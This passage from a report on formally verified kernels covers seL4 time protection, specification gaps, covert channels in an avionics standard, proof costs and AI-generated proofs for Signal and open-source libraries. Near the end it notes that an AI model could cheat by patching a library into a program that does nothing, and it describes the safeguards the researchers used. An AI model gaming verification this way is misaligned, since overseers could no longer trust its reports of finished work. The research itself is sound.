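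Flushing creates a new channel, because the processor has to write changed data back to main memory before clearing the cache. The more lines Vault has changed, the longer the switch takes, and Net can measure the delay. The kernel therefore pads each switch, waiting until a fixed time that allows for the slowest possible flush.

Finally, the kernel has to keep one domain's interrupts out of another's turn. Otherwise Vault can set a timer to go off while Net is running. In the experiment, such an interrupt split the receiver's 10-millisecond turn into two stretches, averaging 0.5 and 9.5 milliseconds.

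### What the measurements found

Ge and colleagues measured how much a receiver could learn from each channel per round, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random variation makes even a closed channel appear to leak a little. To estimate how large a leak could plausibly appear by chance, they shuffled each set of results to remove any link between secret and timing. The table shows this limit in brackets, and a measured value above it indicates a real leak.

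| Shared hardware | Intel, no defence | Intel, time protection | Arm, no defence | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
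| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

With time protection, every channel on the Arm board is within its limit, but this is weaker evidence for some channels than for others. The branch target buffer leaked only 7.5 millibits without any defence, and the limit in the protected test was 73.5 millibits, so that test would have missed a leak several times the original size. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that samples can never prove the absence of a leak.

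Two channels stayed open on the Intel machine. The one through the instruction cache is negligible, and probably remained because the processor had no instruction for flushing just the first-level caches. The kernel instead had to push out the old contents by reading through a buffer and following a long chain of jumps. Whether that works depends on how the processor chooses which block to displace, and Intel doesn't document this.

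The leak of 50.5 millibits through the second-level cache is more serious, since at that rate leaking a 256-bit key takes only about 5,000 rounds. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which fetches data it predicts a program will need next. When they disabled it, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the limit of 4.1. In later tests Ge found similar gaps on Arm. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the Intel-type platform and both Arm platforms had no way to flush much of the state inside the core. In some cases software also couldn't turn off the feature involved, so no kernel could have closed the channel.

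With time protection, a domain switch took about 30 microseconds on both machines, compared with 271 (Intel) and 414 (Arm) for a full cache flush. An ordinary switch takes less than 2 microseconds, but domains switch only once per turn, and with 10-millisecond turns the padding slowed programs by less than 1%.

Losing half the cache slows some programs more than others. One benchmark on the Intel machine ran 5.5% slower in total. On Arm, a ray-tracing program ran 2% faster, because the attacking program beside it could no longer displace its data from the cache. Messages between processes also became 13 to 15% slower on the Arm board, even within one domain.

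These results don't cover every way to share a machine. A program on one core can signal to another by varying how heavily it uses the memory bus, and Ge and colleagues knew of no hardware that divided the bus precisely enough to prevent this. To stop an untrusted program from leaking its own data, they therefore allow only one domain to run at a time, even on a machine with several cores. Different domains also can't share a core through hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one core at once.

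### A flush instruction for RISC-V

Kernel developers can't add a missing reset to an Intel or Arm chip, but anyone can modify an open-source RISC-V core such as CVA6. Wistoff and colleagues added an instruction, fence.t, to CVA6 and tried three versions.

The first cleared the caches, TLBs and branch predictors, which attackers were known to exploit. A small leak of 10.7 millibits remained, above the limit of 1.6. Part of the cause was the pseudo-random number generator that decides which cache line to replace. Its state depended on earlier activity, and nobody had thought to reset it.

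The second version also cleared that generator and every other such component the researchers could identify. This closed most channels, but one reappeared in some runs at 248 millibits. The reset signal reached different parts of the core at slightly different times, so a part that still held old information could pass it to one that had already been cleared.

In the third version they reversed the default, so that the core resets everything except the registers and other state that programs are allowed to keep. Nine of ten measurements were then within their limits, and the tenth was 13.5 millibits against a limit of 13.4. Since the limit is a 95% bound, about one leak-free measurement in twenty should exceed it, so this is no cause for concern. The default matters because people forget things when they write lists, as seL4's programmers did with the register PAR_EL1. An item missing from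 a list of things to clear can leak for years, whereas one missing from a list of things to keep is soon noticed because the program misbehaves.

The instruction also does the padding by waiting until a set time after the timer interrupt. At 1,000 switches per second on a 1 GHz processor, it takes about 2% of the running time, and nearly all of that 2% is spent writing the data cache back to memory.

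CVA6 is a simple core that executes instructions in order. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) studied OpenC910, a commercial core that reorders instructions for speed. Resetting everything at once would break this core, because it constantly moves the program's registers around a larger set of physical ones and needs a table to find them again. That table also affects timing, so it can't simply be left out of the reset. Software therefore saves the registers to memory before the reset and loads them back afterwards. OpenC910 already had instructions for most of the clearing, so the team had to add only one. The average slowdown was 1.0%.

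They ran the design on a reprogrammable chip at 50 MHz and reported results for three channels, all of which were closed. They padded each switch to 15,000 cycles, which was enough in all their experiments. A proof would need a worst-case switch time established by analysis, because a single slower switch could leak information.

### Proving it without exact timings

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) proposes a way to prove properties of timing without a model of how long each instruction takes. Manufacturers don't publish such a model, and it would be too complicated to reason about anyway. Let h be all the hardware state that can affect the speed of the next step, and let f(h) be the time the step takes. If h is the same in two runs, then so is f(h), whatever f is.

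So the prover again compares two runs that differ only in Vault's secret and shows that Net's clock advances equally in both:

- When Net executes an ordinary instruction, h consists of the state inside the core, which the kernel reset before Net's turn, and Net's own colours of the shared cache. Vault can affect neither.
- When Net makes a system call, h also includes Net's copy of the kernel and a few variables that all copies share. The kernel must access those variables in the same way whatever Vault has done.
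- When the timer ends a turn, the kernel flushes the core and waits until a fixed time, so the next turn starts at the same moment in both runs.

This replaces a question about time with one about which domain can affect which state, and the existing seL4 proofs already cover questions of that kind.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) tried to carry out the plan in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* and found it harder in practice. The contents of a cache depend on the order in which a program accesses memory. The seL4 specification doesn't fix that order, and both the compiler and the processor can change it. The team therefore recorded only the set of addresses the kernel might access, erring on the large side. If the kernel looks up one slot in a table, for example, the set can include the whole table. Their proof covers every possible sequence of reads and writes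 within the set.

Isabelle checked their main theorem, which in simplified form is:

*If a kernel has the confidentiality property with these sets included, touches only memory in the running domain's partition, and carries out each domain switch correctly, then it is still confidential after caches and a clock are added to the model.*

The theorem applies to any kernel that meets the conditions, but the team hadn't yet proved that seL4 meets them. The theorem also assumes a single core and domains that never communicate.

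The attempt had already exposed a weakness in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had loaded the shared kernel variables into the cache at every switch to keep their cache state the same. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads can guarantee this without knowing exactly how the cache replaces its blocks. They expect to avoid the problem by giving each domain its own copy of nearly all these variables and always accessing the rest in the same order. They also replaced cloning at run time with kernel copies that the system sets up at startup. A leak of 9.6 millibits through a shared kernel fell to 0.1, the level of chance.

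The proof relies on what the researchers call a new hardware-software contract. Manufacturers would have to promise more than an instruction set does today:

- software can reset all state inside the core, and the time this takes depends only on that state;
- software can divide the shared caches, and the speed of an access depends only on the blocks that compete for the same space;
- software can wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt;
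- the reset has a known maximum duration, as does any kernel operation that begins just before the interrupt.

A manufacturer could keep these promises without revealing how its caches work. But if the reset misses even one component that stores traces, the theorem does not apply to that chip, and the kernel developers may never find out.

Even a complete proof would cover only leaks through shared hardware. Suppose Vault encrypts messages for Net and takes longer with some keys than with others. Net then learns something about the key from when each message arrives. Heiser and colleagues suggest that the kernel hold every message until a fixed time, but the system's designer has to choose a time late enough for the slowest case.

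### Where the work stood in 2026

No proof of time protection covers a released version of seL4. In April 2024 Heiser wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the feature was still experimental and not in the main version of the kernel.

A lack of money caused part of the delay. *Time Protection*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports that work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and resumed in 2025 with funds from Germany's Cyberagentur. The page also states that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add fence.t to the instruction set, and PlanV, a Munich company, is to verify the circuitry that implements it.

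The existing proofs were the other obstacle. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September, reported that adding the sets of touched addresses to the specification broke many of them. Many proofs depend on some operation changing nothing, but now even a read changed the set. After the team had repaired some of the proofs, more than 685 were still broken, not counting those at the lower levels.

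The team now instead gives each domain a fixed set of addresses and aims to prove that no reference in the domain's kernel data points outside that set. Reads then change no state, so the old proofs still hold. In September the proof for the abstract specification was still in progress, and the one for the C code was further from completion. Both are for 64-bit RISC-V and for domains that don't communicate.

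Useful systems need to communicate, and even one-way communication can leak information backwards. Under the noninterference theorem, a notification can carry information from Net to Vault without any flowing back. But the kernel has to write to Vault's memory to deliver the notification, and how long the write takes depends on what Vault has been doing, so Net can learn something about Vault's activity by timing its own call. Shared memory has a similar problem. Even if Vault only reads a buffer that Net has written, the read can displace blocks from the cache, which Net can detect by timing its next access.

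Varun Sethu, a student in the group, tested ways to close the timing channel through shared memory on existing hardware in 2025. Copying the data between separate buffers during the switch closed the channel but added 19 to 34% overhead per page. Reserving some colours for shared buffers wastes cache, because a typical Arm board has only 16 colours. Reading other data to push the buffer out of the cache still left a leak when the buffer was large.

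The researchers are now using Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform from ETH Zürich that has fence.t and a last-level cache with adjustable partitions. Software can flush each partition separately, which should allow domains to share memory without copying. In September the researchers were still adding the padding for those flushes and had not yet verified any of the one-way channels.

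## How can a proved specification still be the wrong one?

The faults beneath seL4 came from false assumptions about hardware or unproved code, so they were model gaps. A verified kernel can also fail its users when every assumption is true, because the proof shows only that the kernel meets its specification. A specification gap is a difference between what the specification demands and what users need.

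### A queue that leaks by design

Suppose a small kernel carries messages from Net to Vault, and the policy again lets information flow from Net to Vault but not back. The kernel keeps a queue with room for four messages. Its specification has two operations:

- send(m), for Net: if the queue holds fewer than four messages, add m to the end and return OK. Otherwise change nothing and return FULL.
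- receive(), for Vault: if the queue holds a message, remove the oldest and return it. Otherwise return EMPTY.

The C code stores the messages in an array of four slots. A refinement proof, like the one for the capability lookup, shows that the code behaves exactly as specified. Most programmers would see nothing odd in that specification, since a sender usually needs to know whether its message got through.

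But Vault can use the queue to send a secret to Net, one bit at a time:

1. Net sends messages until it gets FULL.
2. In its turn, Vault receives one message to signal a 1, or none to signal a 0.
3. Net sends one more message. OK means 1 and FULL means 0.

After step 3 the queue is full again in either case, so the two programs can repeat from step 2. With one-millisecond turns, sending a 256-bit key takes about half a second. Net doesn't need a clock, because this is a storage channel.

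The only way to close the channel is to change the specification. Better hardware wouldn't help, and if a programmer noticed the leak and made send return OK every time, the proof would fail because the specification requires FULL.

*Nickel*, by Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues, describes a different kind of fault, a model gap, in mCertiKOS, another small verified kernel. The mCertiKOS specification treats loading a new process's program file as a step that does nothing, but the real kernel allocates pages for the file and uses some of the process's memory quota. The fault was a false description of the loading step, not a poor choice of requirements. The researchers removed the mismatch in their own version of the kernel by loading each page only when the process first needs it.

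Attempting a noninterference proof would expose the leaking queue. Suppose two states differ only in Vault's secret bit, the queue is full in both, and Vault receives a message only if the bit is 1. If Net's view includes whether the queue is full, Vault's step changes that view in one run and not in the other, so the proof fails at Vault's step. If Net's view leaves this out, the two states remain the same in that view, but Net's next send returns OK in one and FULL in the other, so the proof fails at Net's step.

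### Why nobody can prove that a specification is right

A proof connects formal statements, such as a program and its specification. People's expectations of a kernel are informal, so, as Heiser points out, nobody can prove that a specification has every property they expect. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) states more generally that no algorithm can ensure that a program's formal specification matches what the user meant. Someone could write the expectations down in formal logic, but that would be another specification, and people would have to judge whether it was right.

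This regress is easier to manage because the new statement can be much shorter than the old one. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues built Nickel to check automatically whether a specification obeys a policy on information flow. They used it on a new kernel, NiStar, whose interface specification has 714 lines and whose policy has 26. A reader who would miss an error code that leaks information among 714 lines has a fair chance of judging 26 lines about who may send information to whom. The seL4 security theorems serve the same purpose for seL4's abstract specification, which had about 4,900 lines in its early form.

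However, Nickel's short definition of noninterference, like the seL4 theorem, leaves out physical effects such as timing. In their account of the original seL4 proof, Heiser and his colleagues also noted that the definition of "secure" depends on the application.

Writing the proof also improves a specification. During the first of seL4's two refinement proofs, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half related to faults in the design or its algorithms, such as a missing check on input from a user program, and the rest were meant to simplify the proof. But a refinement proof reveals a flaw in the specification only if the flaw obstructs the proof, and the FULL reply in the toy kernel would not.

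### Covert channels in an avionics standard

The toy kernel's flaw also exists in a published standard. ARINC 653 defines how an aircraft's operating system should divide one computer among several applications, so that a fault in one doesn't disturb the others. It describes 57 services in more than 100 pages of ordinary prose. In *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels*, Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017) translated a major part of the standard into Isabelle and tried to prove that information flowed only along the configured channels. The work took about 12 person-months and 7,800 lines of proof.

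The researchers' first specification followed the standard exactly, and parts of the proof failed, which exposed covert channels in the standard. The researchers then compared their specification with the source code of three kernels built to the standard: the commercial VxWorks 653 and the open-source XtratuM and POK. The proof and the code review together revealed six covert channels.

| Channel | ARINC 653 | VxWorks 653 | XtratuM | POK |
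|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender learns that a queue is full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel doesn't check who owns a port | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Partitions share one pool of port numbers | Possible | Yes | No | No |
| Partition schedule depends on what partitions do | No | Possible | Possible | No |
| Partitions share one pool of process numbers | Possible | No | No | No |
| Kernel doesn't check who owns a process | Yes | Yes | No | No |

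"Possible" means that a careless design choice or an optional feature would open the channel.

In the first channel, which is the toy example, XtratuM keeps one buffer between the sender and the receiver. The send call returns an error when the buffer is full, and the receiver controls when the buffer has room again.

A port is a partition's end of a message channel, and programs refer to it by number. In VxWorks 653, the send call didn't check that the port belonged to the caller. Suppose partition B may send to partition C, but partition A may not send to anyone. A malicious program in A could guess the number of B's port and send a secret through it, and C would receive the secret as an ordinary message from B.

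XtratuM and POK don't have this second channel, so a careful developer can evidently close it and still follow the standard. All three kernels have the first channel, because the standard requires the kernel to report a full queue to the sender. A kernel proved to conform fully to ARINC 653 would therefore contain that leak.

In an earlier paper, *Reasoning About Information Flow Security of Separation Kernels with Channel-based Communication* (2015), Zhao, Sanán and colleagues considered three known ways to close this leak. The first is an unlimited queue, which never fills up, but a sender could use it to exhaust the machine's memory. The second is to block the sender until there is room, but their model didn't allow communication to block a partition. They chose the third, which is to discard the message when the queue is full and not tell the sender.

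That repair closes the channel, but ARINC 653 forbids losing messages on these queues because an engineer designing flight controls wants to know if a command didn't arrive. The standard was written for safety and serves that purpose, but it became a security problem as vendors began to sell a single kernel for both safety and security systems. A proof can't settle whether the specification is "wrong", because that depends on who is using it.

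The findings have limits. Zhao and colleagues assumed that all the code in every partition is malicious, which is pessimistic for certified flight software. They found the channels in the three kernels by reading the code, and they describe possible attacks but don't report running any.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that already had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive the loss of one, and the protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the prototypes and found 16 faults.

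| Where the fault lay | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot could destroy the data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepted a program although the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The 11 interface faults were model gaps. The verified part of each system relied on a thin layer of unverified code to use the network and the disk, and that layer didn't behave as the proof assumed. Verdi's layer, for example, used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check client input for them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first and the server would carry out both. Nine of the 11 faults made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to stay available.

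One of these crashes happened in code generated from a verified function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof showed that the function computed the right answer, but didn't cover how much memory the computation needed.

The tool faults could make developers believe in a proof that didn't exist, which makes them different from model gaps and specification gaps. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading at the line that reported the end of verification, so it missed the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. The IronFleet package also contained a prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. Together, the two faults could make the tool accept any program, even one with a false assertion. The core of the verifier, which does the reasoning, was not at fault.

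The IronFleet specification fault is the most instructive, because the experts disagreed about whether it was a fault. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code ignored the duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. The developers replied that they already knew this, and that their understanding of the correctness property didn't include protection against duplicates. They added a comment to the source code. The other specification fault was in a Chapar test program, where a check could never fail because it repeated a condition already known to be true.

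The proofs worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol faults in the verified systems and found none. One year of fault reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol faults, at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

Their paper also gives the best reason not to treat the 16 faults as an argument against verification. The faults were at the edges of the verified code, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, so developers know where to look. The rest of the trusted base, including the operating system, was vastly larger. The researchers built a toolkit, PK, that tests those edges by duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and giving the verifier bad programs. It detects 13 of the 16 faults.

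I think the reply is right about where to start, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

The researchers designed PK after finding the faults, so its result of 13 out of 16 doesn't predict how many new faults it would catch. They also focused on source code and specifications and excluded operating system and hardware faults, which partly explains why the faults cluster where they do. Even in a small, known region, a fault can go unnoticed for years. The seL4 Foundation reports a fairly high density of tests for machine interfaces such as caching, yet the cache-maintenance crash on 32-bit Arm remained until 2026.

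### How developers check a specification

People usually check a specification by reading it. Developers often argue that careful review is enough because specifications are much shorter than the code and proofs, but *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. They tested the specifications of six open-source verified systems and found ten faults, at least one in each. They also cite a verified financial contract, already in use, whose specification was partly vacuous. Reviewers had missed this, and the contract had a flaw that allowed double spending.

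The simplest example is a sorting program. A beginner might specify that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also say that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. One of the ten real faults was just as basic. The specification for encryption in an Amazon Web Services library would have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte for every message.

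Some of these faults are easy to find automatically. IronSpec warns the developer if a specification doesn't connect the output to the input. It also tightens the specification slightly and reruns the proof on the unchanged code. If the proof still passes, the code does something the original specification didn't require, and the developer has to decide whether that matters. Of the 61 tightened versions that still passed in the tests, Goldweber and colleagues dismissed 13 as false alarms. Fonseca and colleagues changed the code instead, disabling pieces of IronFleet at random to see whether the proof would fail.

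Neither method would catch the leak in the toy kernel, because the kernel's output depends on its input and its code does only what the specification requires. Ordinary testing wouldn't help either, because a tester would fill the queue, expect FULL and get it. Tests do show whether an interface suits the people who use it, and the seL4 Foundation describes its tests of verified code as tests of the specification. Random testing can also take little effort. Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey reported on the blog Proofs and Intuitions in May 2026 that it helped them find specifications that were too weak in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation. In a keynote at a programming-languages conference, Kim (2026) recommended both trying to prove each proposed property and testing it on the real system.

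Developers can also prove consequences of a specification and check whether those are what they want. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value. The request should add only one, so the theorem confirmed that the specification allowed a request to be executed more than once. Noninterference is the same kind of consequence. Because it is stated for every possible run, it exposes the leaking queue when the other checks don't.

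Small proofs about particular cases can reveal errors that cancel out. Goldweber and colleagues studied a verified blockchain consensus protocol whose specification describes what an attacker can do. The specified attacker was too weak because it couldn't pass on some signatures it had received, and too strong because it could include honest participants' signatures that it had never received. The complete safety proof still passed. When the researchers corrected only the first error, the proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the protocol was unsafe.

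A second team can write the specification again from the same source. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues did this for the communication services in ARINC 653, working from the standard's pseudocode. The work took one person a week, and their verification tool, Nickel, found the same three covert channels that Zhao and colleagues had found in those services. After the team fixed them, the check succeeded in eight seconds. The team already knew about the channels, so the result is better evidence for the earlier findings than for what a fresh reader would have noticed.

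## How large can a verified kernel be, and what does the proof cost?

People can write and check a kernel's specification in months, but proving that the code meets it has usually taken years. This is the main reason verified kernels are small. In 2026 AI systems began to write proofs far longer than any people had written by hand. Whether that makes a large verified kernel practical depends on why the earlier proofs took so much work.

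### What the seL4 proof cost

According to Heiser, the original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. That is about 24 lines of proof per line of code, and roughly 770 lines of code verified per person-year.

Many accounts give a total larger than the 11 person-years spent on verifying seL4 itself. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2 person-years to build the kernel and 20 to verify it. The two totals are consistent, because the seL4 team's 20 person-years included 9 spent on proof tools, libraries and extensions to Isabelle that other projects could reuse. The team expected that a similar kernel would need only about 6 person-years with the same tools.

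Since 2009, researchers have added security theorems, new features and more processors, which has brought the proofs to well over a million lines. Repeating a theorem for another processor is slow. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm more than two years after the functional correctness proof, although the same theorems already existed for other processors. The correctness proof for the real-time configuration also took years.

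Heiser argues that the original effort was no greater than for high-assurance software built by traditional methods, which comes without a proof. But he says that only a component as widely reusable as seL4 can justify that effort.

### Why effort grows with the square of size

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. He cites a 2015 study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, who examined about 15,000 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a large proof, from seL4 and two other big Isabelle projects. They found that the length of a lemma's proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, measured by counting the definitions the statement depends on. Earlier work by the same group had found that effort is proportional to proof length, so effort should also grow with the square of statement size.

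A likely reason is that any operation can break any invariant. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants gives the prover 100 combinations to consider, and a kernel with 20 of each gives 400.

Suppose that someone wants to verify a kernel whose specification is ten times as large as seL4's, and take 11 person-years as the cost of one seL4:

- As a single piece: 10² × 11 = 1,100 person-years.
- As ten separate modules, each as large as seL4: 10 × 11 = 110 person-years.

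Splitting a specification of size n into k equal modules reduces the effort from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because each module also needs a specification of its interface to the others. If interfaces make every module 30% larger, the total for ten modules rises to 10 × 1.3² × 11, or about 186 person-years, which is still about a sixth of the effort for a single piece. The modules would have to become more than three times as large before splitting no longer reduced the effort.

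These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Matichuk and colleagues studied individual lemmas, and nobody has verified a kernel ten times the size of seL4 to test whether the same curve applies to whole systems.

A microkernel can't easily benefit from being split into modules, because its designers have already moved out everything that could stand alone, and what remains is tightly connected. When seL4 deletes a thread, for example, it must take the thread off the scheduler's queue, remove it from any mailbox where it is waiting, delete the capabilities it holds and free its memory. A module for threads would need an interface that described most of the scheduler, the message system and the capability tables.

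Programs outside the kernel are easier to verify separately. Heiser reports early evidence that automatic tools can verify operating-system components of fewer than 500 lines one at a time, because seL4 ensures that the components interact only through their interfaces. In a monolithic kernel, where any driver can write to any memory, the prover would first have to show that each driver does not change other components' data.

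### CertiKOS and several cores

Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues at Yale found a way to divide up a kernel's proof by building the kernel in layers. Their CertiKOS project produced mC2, a kernel of about 6,500 lines of C and assembly, in 2016. The bottom layer is the processor. The memory allocator runs on it, page tables use the allocator, threads use the page tables, and so on up to the system calls.

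The team proved each layer against a specification that describes everything the layers above can observe. Once the allocator's proof was complete, they could prove facts about page tables without looking at the allocator's code again. This method constrains the design because code in a lower layer can't depend on a higher one, which rules out some of the interdependence that makes seL4 hard to split.

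mC2 also runs on several processor cores that share one kernel, which no seL4 proof yet covers. The difficulty is that another core can change shared data between any two steps. The team handled this by treating the history of shared data as a log of events and proving the code for one core at a time.

A lock can work like the queue at a bakery. A core takes the next ticket number, waits until the display shows that number, uses the shared data, and then advances the display by one. The proof for core 1 assumes that the other cores follow two rules: only the core whose turn it is advances the display, and it does so eventually. The proof must also show that core 1 follows both rules. Every core runs the same code, so each core's proof establishes what the others assume, and the proofs combine into one for the whole machine.

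The Yale team reported about two person-years of work for the concurrent kernel. That seems small beside the effort for seL4, but the team already had a verified single-core kernel and the framework for its layers. The kernels also provide different features, and seL4's original effort included solving many problems for the first time. Still, the comparison suggests that a kernel designed around its proof can handle concurrency without a huge increase in effort. The proof assumed that all cores see one another's writes in a single common order, which real x86 processors don't fully guarantee.

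### SeKVM and a verified core inside Linux

Another way to keep the proof small is to verify only part of a large system. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, and many cloud companies use it. In 2021, Shih-Wei Li, Jason Nieh and colleagues at Columbia University modified the Arm version to create SeKVM. They moved the operations that protect virtual machines into a core of about 3,800 lines and left Linux and the rest of KVM outside the trusted base.

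The core runs at the processor's hypervisor level, with Linux below it in privilege. When Linux wants to give a page of memory to a virtual machine, it goes through these steps:

1. Linux chooses a page and asks the core to assign it.
2. The core checks that the page doesn't already belong to another virtual machine.
3. It removes the page from the memory that Linux can access.
4. It adds the page to the virtual machine's page table.

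When the virtual machine stops, the core erases the page before returning it. The core also saves each virtual machine's registers where Linux can't read them. Linux still schedules the machines, runs the device drivers and decides how much memory each one gets.

The Columbia team proved in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) that neither a malicious Linux nor a malicious neighbouring virtual machine could read or alter a virtual machine's private data. The theorem doesn't cover availability, since Linux can still prevent a virtual machine from running. It also excludes data that a virtual machine sends to storage or the network, which the virtual machine has to encrypt itself. The proof took about two person-years.

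The first proof assumed that memory accesses happen in program order, which Arm processors don't guarantee. Members of the team later worked out conditions under which the result also holds on hardware that reorders accesses, and proved that the core meets them. No one had reported an attack through this gap between the model and the hardware before they closed it.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

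Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025, together with its Graviton5 server processor. The engine is a small component that separates customers' virtual machines, and Amazon claims that formal verification establishes their isolation from one another and from Amazon's operators. This would bring verified isolation to far more ordinary users than any earlier kernel did.

*Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus, one of the tools involved. It checks programs written in Rust against specifications that developers write beside the code. According to the article, Amazon has used Verus on "key components" of the engine.

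That is a narrower statement than the company's general claim. Proving each component correct doesn't prove that the whole system enforces isolation unless a further theorem connects the component proofs, and any component outside the proofs must still be trusted. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the isolation theorem, its assumptions, and code and proofs to rerun. The seL4 developers publish all of these for their kernel. Amazon's claim may be accurate, but its statements about the engine are weaker evidence than a proof anyone can check.

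| System | Verified code | Proof effort | Main property proved | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,500 lines of C | 11 person-years, or 20 with tools | C code matches specification | Hardware, assembly, boot code, compiler |
| CertiKOS (mC2) | 6,500 lines of C and assembly | About 2 person-years on top of earlier work | Code matches specification on several cores | Hardware, boot loader, ordering of memory accesses |
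| SeKVM | 3,800 lines of C and assembly | About 2 person-years | Confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data | Hardware, secure start-up, software tools |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | – | – | Isolation of virtual machines, according to Amazon | Hardware, tools, any unproved component |

All the sizes in the table are below 10,000 lines. SeKVM protects virtual machines from a system of millions of lines, but it keeps their secrecy from depending on that code, so nobody had to prove anything about what the code does.

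### Six million lines of proof for Signal

In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would transform the economics of verification. Language models often produce convincing nonsense, but this is much less dangerous in writing proofs than in most jobs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Within a year, two large projects had put this idea into practice.

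*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean, a proof assistant, and other agents search for proofs without human help. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification, so an agent can't succeed by proving something easier. Google DeepMind applied the system to the messaging app Signal.

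The agents worked on the compiled machine code of libsignal, Signal's core library, using a formal model of 64-bit Arm instructions. They left the library's code unchanged. The theorems cover the handshake by which two phones agree on a key and the "ratchet" that keeps replacing the key afterwards. Among other things, the proofs establish:

- authentication: each side is communicating with the party it thinks it is;
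- forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys can't decrypt earlier messages;
- post-compromise security: after an attacker loses access, later messages become safe again.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than thirty times the length of the original seL4 proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement, gives a lower figure of over three million. Neither number measures difficulty well, because agents have little reason to be concise and proofs about machine instructions are naturally longer than proofs about C.

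The 26,000 lines that people still have to trust, which make up the specifications and the processor model, are more informative. There are 250 lines of proof for each of them, so a reviewer has far less to check. Even so, 26,000 lines is more than twice the size of the seL4 kernel and about five times the length of its early abstract specification. Part of that work doesn't have to be repeated, because the processor model can be reused for other programs.

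The verified program also covered only part of Signal. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it was a test binary for one-to-one sessions and messages that didn't include all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels and key generation among the exclusions. If a phone generated predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages even though all the theorems still held.

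### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs, produced with the verification company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers reused fuzz harnesses instead of writing specifications. These harnesses are short test programs that feed random input to a library to try to make it crash.

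Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one RISC-V program, with added checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. The AI model Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker verifies it.
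4. If Claude finds a real fault, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude starts on that one.

The model can cheat in step 4, since the easiest program to prove safe is one that does nothing. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited all the changes.

The procedure covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of faults, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

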